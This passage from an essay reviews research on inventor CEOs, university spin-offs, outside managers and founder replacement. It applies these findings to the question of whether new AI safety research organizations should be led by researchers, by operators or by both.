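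Islam and Zein also looked at changes of chief executive that seemed unrelated to the company's prospects, and found evidence that the inventors had caused the improvement. They think inventors are better at evaluating, choosing and carrying out projects related to their own experience. Of these studies, theirs best supports the claim that leaders can't fully delegate research judgement. Chief executives who were not inventors could hire research directors, and presumably most did, but their companies still produced less valuable patents.

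But a company may file more patents in its chief executive's field partly because the chief executive moves money there. The patents' higher value suggests the company spent the money well, but another field might have been a better choice. A chief executive who favoured a field because it suited their own talents, as Shlegeris did with interpretability at Redwood, could still look successful in a count of patents from that field.

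Bostan and Mian (2018), in *Inventor CEOs and Firm Innovation*, found a similar advantage for inventors among companies run by their founders, which are closer to a new safety organization. Companies led by inventors also tolerated failure better. That may help in a field where most ideas don't work, since staff who fear punishment for a failed experiment will choose ones they expect to work. But founders also have to know when to give up, and Redwood's researchers think they were too slow to do so.

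A third study, *The value of managerial ability and general ability for inventor CEOs* (2021), casts some doubt on the idea that the best leader is an inventor who is also an excellent manager. It found that companies were more innovative when their inventor chief executives had greater general ability, but less innovative when those executives had greater managerial ability. Perhaps very efficient managers cut speculative projects. If so, a researcher and an operator who start an organization together could have the same problem when the operator controls the budget, and the researcher would need enough power to protect those projects. But this is a single result from companies that have to satisfy shareholders as well as innovate.

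### What carries over to a new organization

Research judgement and management both matter more in a safety organization of five to twenty people than in a university. A vice-chancellor takes over an institution that already has a finance office, a payroll and a steady income. A founder has to create all of these, usually without a deputy for each. Poor administration that might slow a university down can close a new organization before anyone knows whether its research is any good.

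A vice-chancellor also doesn't choose what most academics study. The founder of a group of ten may choose every project and interview every researcher, so bad judgement can waste the whole group's time. Research judgement could therefore have a larger effect in a new organization than Goodall found in universities. Management could have a larger effect too, and her data can't show which would increase more.

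The leaders in these studies had also gone through much more selection than founders do. The average economics chair had finished a doctorate 21 years before becoming chair, while Hobbhahn was still writing his thesis when he co-founded Apollo. Vice-chancellors had usually spent years in smaller management jobs, where colleagues could see how well they managed. A funder who backs a brilliant researcher with no management record takes a risk that the universities in Goodall's sample mostly avoided. Goodall herself warns that not all outstanding researchers will make good managers or leaders.

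Her clearest result also took nine years to appear, about as long as vice-chancellors typically served (eight to ten years). Coefficient Giving's first grants to new founders are much shorter, so it will have to decide whether to renew them with little evidence of a founder's research judgement.

Citations may be a worse guide in AI safety than in economics. They work best in established fields where people broadly agree on what good research is, but safety researchers still disagree about which questions matter. A leading machine learning researcher may also have earned most of their citations for work that made AI more capable. The inventors in Islam and Zein's study had an advantage in the technologies they knew, which supports Nanda's preference for founders with experience in AI safety. A funder who wants to start an interpretability laboratory should therefore care more about a candidate's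 record in interpretability than about fame in another branch of science.

Hiring is the leader's task most likely to matter in both settings. University heads said they improved research by choosing good people, and departments that were good at attracting and keeping staff did better research. A founder who can't judge researchers needs a partner who can and who has real power over appointments. None of these studies shows whether that partner also has to run the organization. Research on university spin-offs addresses that question more directly.

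## Whether science start-ups do better with outside managers

University spin-offs are the closest well-studied parallel to a safety research organization that researchers and an operator start together. These companies develop technology from a university's research, usually with the inventors among their founders. Those academics often have no business experience, so many spin-offs bring in a surrogate entrepreneur, an outsider who leads or co-leads the company. Spin-offs with outsiders on the founding team tend to sell more. But the study that looked most closely at ownership found that these spin-offs also produced fewer patents, and that their sales grew more slowly when the outsiders owned more than half of the company.

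### Surrogate entrepreneurs

Franklin, Wright and Lockett (2001), in *Academic and Surrogate Entrepreneurs in University Spin-Out Companies*, surveyed technology transfer staff at 57 British universities about the advantages and drawbacks of having academics or surrogates (outside entrepreneurs) lead spin-offs. Universities that had launched the most start-ups viewed surrogates more favorably, and the researchers concluded that combining academics and surrogates might work best. But the survey measured opinions, not how the companies performed. Universities with many start-ups may have favored surrogates because surrogates had succeeded there, or just because professors had no time to run so many companies.

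A later study, *The importance of surrogate entrepreneurship for incubated Swedish technology ventures* (Lundqvist, 2014), did measure results at 170 companies from 16 incubators. The incubators had helped 59 of the companies recruit a surrogate, and those 59 had significantly higher growth and revenue than the rest. The same was true among companies built on academic technology. But the incubators may have helped the companies they thought most promising, and a good manager with several offers will also pick the most promising one. Either would make surrogates look more useful than they were.

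Some outside managers seek out scientists to start a company with. Global Venturing's *Professor and entrepreneur* describes how Vaysh Kewada, who had worked at an investment fund linked to Oxford University, looked for academics and research to build a business on and then started the chip company Salience Labs. Kewada runs the business and the academics run the technology, a division of work much like Goodfire's.

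The same article quotes Riam Kanso, who thinks it is much easier to teach a doctoral student to run a company than to teach a business person quantum physics. Kanso runs a programme that turns doctoral students into founders, so this claim partly promotes the programme, and only two of its 130 start-ups had gone public or been bought by another company. Kanso also expects students to need help eventually, because after about seven years a company's problems have more to do with people than with technology.

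### Who owns the company

*Incorporating non-academics in academic spin-off entrepreneurial teams* (Ben-Hafaïedh, Micozzi and Pattitoni, 2022) studied 164 of the 290 academic spin-offs that started in Italy between 2000 and 2007. The average founding team had five members and the average company had about €208,000 in assets, so they were about as small as a new safety organization. About three-quarters of the teams included someone who wasn't an academic. The paper compared how fast the companies' sales grew between their second and fourth years, and how many patents and licences each registered.

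Sales grew much faster at companies with outsiders on the team. The average growth score was 1.17, and teams with outsiders scored 1.10 higher than academic-only teams, after controls for team size, company assets and venture capital. But academic-only teams registered about 3.3 times as many patents and licences a year. Some of that difference may reflect who was on the team, since at a given team size each outsider took a place that another researcher could have filled. A company whose invention is nearly ready to sell also has more reason to recruit a business person and less reason to keep patenting.

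Outsiders held more than half of the shares in 16 percent of the companies, or about 26. Sales at those companies grew more slowly than at the others, by 0.64 on the same scale. Ben-Hafaïedh and colleagues conclude that outsiders generally help, but do harm when they overpower the academics. They explain this with a faultline, a line along which a team can split into two camps. Here the camps are academics, who tend to want the best technology, and outsiders, who tend to want sales. The researchers expect a stronger split when outsiders dominate, but they didn't observe any conflict. They inferred the two camps from whether each founder was an academic.

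This finding about the balance of power matters a lot for deciding who should have the final say, but it is uncertain. If outside control made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance seven or eight times in a hundred. Whether outside control looks harmful also depends on the comparison. Combining the two sales results gives a rough growth score of 0.3 for academics alone, 0.6 for companies that outsiders controlled, and 1.6 for companies where outsiders held half or less. This calculation ignores other differences between the companies, but it suggests that outside control was worse than a smaller outside stake and not clearly worse than having no outsiders.

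About eight of the 164 companies had no academic founders. Outsiders probably owned most of those, which would make up nearly a third of the companies outsiders controlled. So the slow growth in that group may come partly from a lack of scientists among the founders, which is a different problem from scientists being outvoted.

The paper also reports that a bigger outside stake weakened the academics' contribution to patents and licences, but this result relies heavily on the same eight companies. Among teams that included academics, one version of the paper's model implies about 1 percent fewer patents and licences for each extra percentage point that outsiders owned, and the other implies almost no change. So there is less evidence that academic control protects research than there is that it goes with better sales.

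Founders' shared experience may matter as well as who owns the shares. Ben-Hafaïedh and colleagues cite work by Visintin and Pittino, who found that mixed teams did better when the two sides had something in common, such as similar previous jobs or membership of the same research team. This supports Hobbhahn's advice to work together for half a year before committing.

A second Italian study suggests that the answer depends on what a funder wants to improve. Sciarelli, Landi and colleagues (2020), in *Academic entrepreneurship*, examined 136 spin-offs in southern Italy and found that the effects of ownership and governance varied with the measure of success. They looked at each company only once, so in some cases success may have changed the ownership.

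### Researchers who know the field

Larger studies have compared start-ups that have academic founders with start-ups that don't. Roche, Conti and Rothaermel (2020), in *Different founders, different venture outcomes*, followed 1,723 American biotechnology and medical device companies started between 2005 and 2012. Those with a professor or student among the founders had about as many patents as the others and raised about as much money. But they were 8.2 percentage points less likely to have exited by May 2016, which is a big gap because only 14 percent of all the companies had done so.

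Academics may have chosen slower projects. The youngest companies in the study were about four years old when it ended, while companies that had an exit took five and a half years on average to reach it. Academics' companies were still slower to reach an exit after adjusting for company age, but they would also have been slower if they had started from less developed science.

Companies with a superstar professor, such as a Nobel laureate, did as well as those without academics and better than companies whose professors published a lot but had no such honours. Either the prizes went to unusually able people or they reassured investors and buyers.

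Roche and colleagues counted a company as academic if it had at least one academic founder. Many of these companies may also have had an experienced business person on the team, so the study can't show whether adding one would have closed the gap.

Hong, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Ventures Founded by Research-oriented Entrepreneurs Outperform?*, came closer to testing that. They matched each of 2,770 start-ups that had a founder with scientific publications to a start-up that had no such founder. The companies in each pair shared a country, an industry, a founding year and a year of first outside investment. When the researcher's publications were in the company's field, the company was about 4 percentage points more likely to have an exit, compared with an average exit rate of 26 percent. When the publications were in a different field, the company had no such advantage and was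 1.6 percentage points less likely to have an especially profitable exit.

Researchers with more citations did better, but those with more papers did not, as Goodall also found for heads of economics departments. In both cases, citations could reflect either judgement or fame.

Researchers working outside their field made up for the disadvantage if they had a co-founder with a degree in business, economics or law, but those working inside their field got no such benefit. This weakens the case for founding pairs, because a safety researcher who starts a safety laboratory is working inside their own field. But the study classified co-founders by their degrees, not by their experience of running organizations. Someone who had managed a laboratory for ten years without one of these degrees would not have counted as the extra co-founder, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from an experienced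 operator.

The test for knowing the field was also loose, since it required only one published article in a broad subject. A computer scientist could pass it without knowing anything about the problem the company was working on, whereas Nanda wants founders to have experience in AI safety itself. Hong and colleagues add that unmeasured differences between the founders could explain their results.

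Dividing founders into academics and everyone else hides a lot of variety. Thys compared 871 academic start-ups with 5,002 others in Germany and found that results varied widely among the academic ones. Some of their founders weren't trying to sell their own research.

Founders also affect what a company works on. *Academic Entrepreneurs and Market Applications in Artificial Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2023) examines whether founders with academic experience build technology that suits more or fewer markets than other founders do. According to a Gies College of Business account of Chattopadhyay's research (2025), academic founders tend to build technology that more industries can use, and the difference starts with which ideas they think are worth pursuing. Adding an operator at the beginning could therefore change what the organization researches as well as how well it runs. Wide usefulness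 isn't always an advantage in AI safety, because a tool that many industries want may also make models more capable.

### Why hired chief executives can look better than they are

Companies often hire an outside chief executive after they have survived a few years and raised money, so anyone who compares hired chief executives with founders may credit the hired ones with success that came before them.

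Suppose researchers start 100 companies and 60 fail within three years. Of the 40 that survive, 20 hire outside chief executives who are exactly as good as the founders they replace. Over the next five years, five companies in each group of 20 fail. If we group all 100 companies by who last ran them, 65 of the 80 led by founders failed (81 percent), compared with 5 of the 20 led by outsiders (25 percent). The outside executives seem to have prevented most of the failures, even though they made no difference.

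In this example, counting only from the date of the hire would solve the problem, because each group would have five failures out of 20. In real life the two groups would probably still differ, since better companies find it easier to attract good managers. Investors add to the difference. *Prominent Investor Influence on Startup* found that start-ups with prominent investors replace their chief executives more often. The replacements are overwhelmingly outsiders who have already been chief executives elsewhere. Experienced outsiders are therefore concentrated in companies with prominent investors, which might have done well anyway.

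All this is a reason to be careful with Gloger's (2026) master's thesis, *Does hiring a professional CEO at the founding stage improve startup outcomes*, which covers 7,143 American and European start-ups with outside funding. Gloger found that founder-led companies raised about 10 percent less money than those with hired chief executives and had nearly twice the odds of failing, but were as likely to have an exit. Among companies that went public, the founder-led ones were worth about twice as much. In AI, founder-led companies also raised more money.

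Despite the title, Gloger recorded who was chief executive when collecting the data, not who had the job at the start. An outsider who arrived in the eighth year counts the same as one who was there on the first day, so the comparison has the same flaw as the invented comparison. The thesis also includes only 132 failures, less than 2 percent of the companies. Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, cite an earlier study of more than 22,000 venture-funded start-ups, 75 percent of which ended up worth nothing to their investors. Gloger's data probably omit many failed companies or list them as active. Gloger acknowledges that failures are underreported and that hired chief executives may have joined stronger companies.

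### What happens when a company replaces its founder

Ewens and Marx found a better way to separate the effect of replacing a founder from the reasons for doing it. They studied 11,929 venture-backed start-ups, about 15 percent of which had replaced at least one founder. In a simple comparison, the companies that replaced a founder did worse. But this may only be because investors step in when a company is already in trouble, which would make a new chief executive look worse than they are.

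To get around this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to work for a rival. When a state enforces these agreements more strictly, start-ups find it harder to hire outside executives and so replace fewer founders. The law changes for every company in the state, whether it is doing well or badly. Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder made a good exit more likely, the opposite of what the simple comparison suggested. The final version of their paper appeared in the peer-reviewed *Review of Financial Studies* in 2018.

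The method works only if the law affected the start-ups' success solely by changing how many founders they replaced. But non-compete agreements also make it harder to recruit engineers, which could affect success. The result also applies mainly to companies whose investors wanted a new manager and could find one only when the law allowed it, so it provides little evidence about whether an outsider should be there from the first day.

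Replacing a founder mattered more when the founder had held one of the top jobs. It also seemed to help more when the founder then left the company, though nearly 40 percent apparently stayed. Perhaps a former leader who stays makes it unclear who is in charge. A safety organization could avoid that confusion by pushing out its founding scientist, but it might lose the person who best understood the research. MIRI instead kept both Soares and Yudkowsky on its board when Bourgon took over.

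Other studies show that changing leaders is risky. In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (2021), Jing Chen reports that among 4,172 Danish start-ups, the best and worst companies were the most likely to replace their founders. Companies that replaced their founders were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. A study of only the survivors or only the failures would therefore have given a one-sided view of whether new managers help.

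Wang (2019), in *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance*, studied young British companies whose senior managers had new opportunities because of a policy to support nearby businesses. Performance fell significantly when senior managers left. This need not contradict Ewens and Marx, who studied investors trying to find a better leader, whereas Wang studied managers who left for better offers. A small safety organization could lose a research director or an operator in the same way if an AI company makes an offer it can't match.

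### Applying the results to safety research

All these studies measure companies by revenue, funding, patents or exits, while a safety nonprofit exists to produce useful research. The results on sales are the least relevant, because knowing what customers will pay for doesn't give a business person a similar advantage in choosing between two alignment experiments. The results on fundraising are more relevant, but the evidence that operators are better at it is weak. Roche and her co-authors found no clear difference in the money raised, and Gloger found a small difference that was reversed in AI.

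Patents and licences are closer to research, and Italian teams made up only of academics produced more of them. A funder should therefore not expect an operator to increase research output in the first few years, when the team is small and each position matters. But researchers mostly patent work that somebody might pay for. A safety team's best work could be showing that a popular method fails, which counts of patents and licences would not capture.

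Spin-offs also start with research that has already produced an invention for the outside manager to develop, whereas a new safety organization may have to change its research question several times. So the spin-off studies probably understate the damage that a leader with poor research judgement could do to a safety organization. The studies apply best to organizations that already have a method, such as one that wants to run established tests on more AI models.

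The findings on founder replacement depend on conditions that few nonprofits share. Venture investors often have board seats, the power to remove a founder, and experienced managers to choose from. They can also offer a new chief executive shares in the company. Ewens and Marx's findings still give safety organizations a reason to plan for a change of leader as they grow, but a board has to be able to make it.

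Hong's finding about fields applies better to AI safety organizations, because knowing a subject should help people choose good projects whether or not they sell anything. Like the results on inventors, it favours people who stay close to their own work. Tsimerman, for example, may need colleagues who know AI safety more than someone with a business degree.

The finding on the balance of power applies best to safety organizations, though the evidence for it is thin, because they also have to decide who can overrule whom. Outsiders should be best at sales, so if giving them control didn't help even with sales, there is little reason to expect it to help with research, which they know less about. This is a reason to bring in an operator early without letting that person outvote the researchers on the agenda. The Italian study measured only ownership, not who made which decisions, so it doesn't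 justify letting researchers overrule the operator on payroll or accounts.

The Italian result is consistent with both an equal pair and a researcher in charge with an operator as second, since the operator has no more than half of the power in either case. The study can't show which is better. In a nonprofit, the balance of power depends on who controls the board, who can dismiss whom, who can sign for the money, and who talks to the funder. An operator with one vote out of three can still end up choosing the research if the other two learn what the funder will pay for only from the operator.
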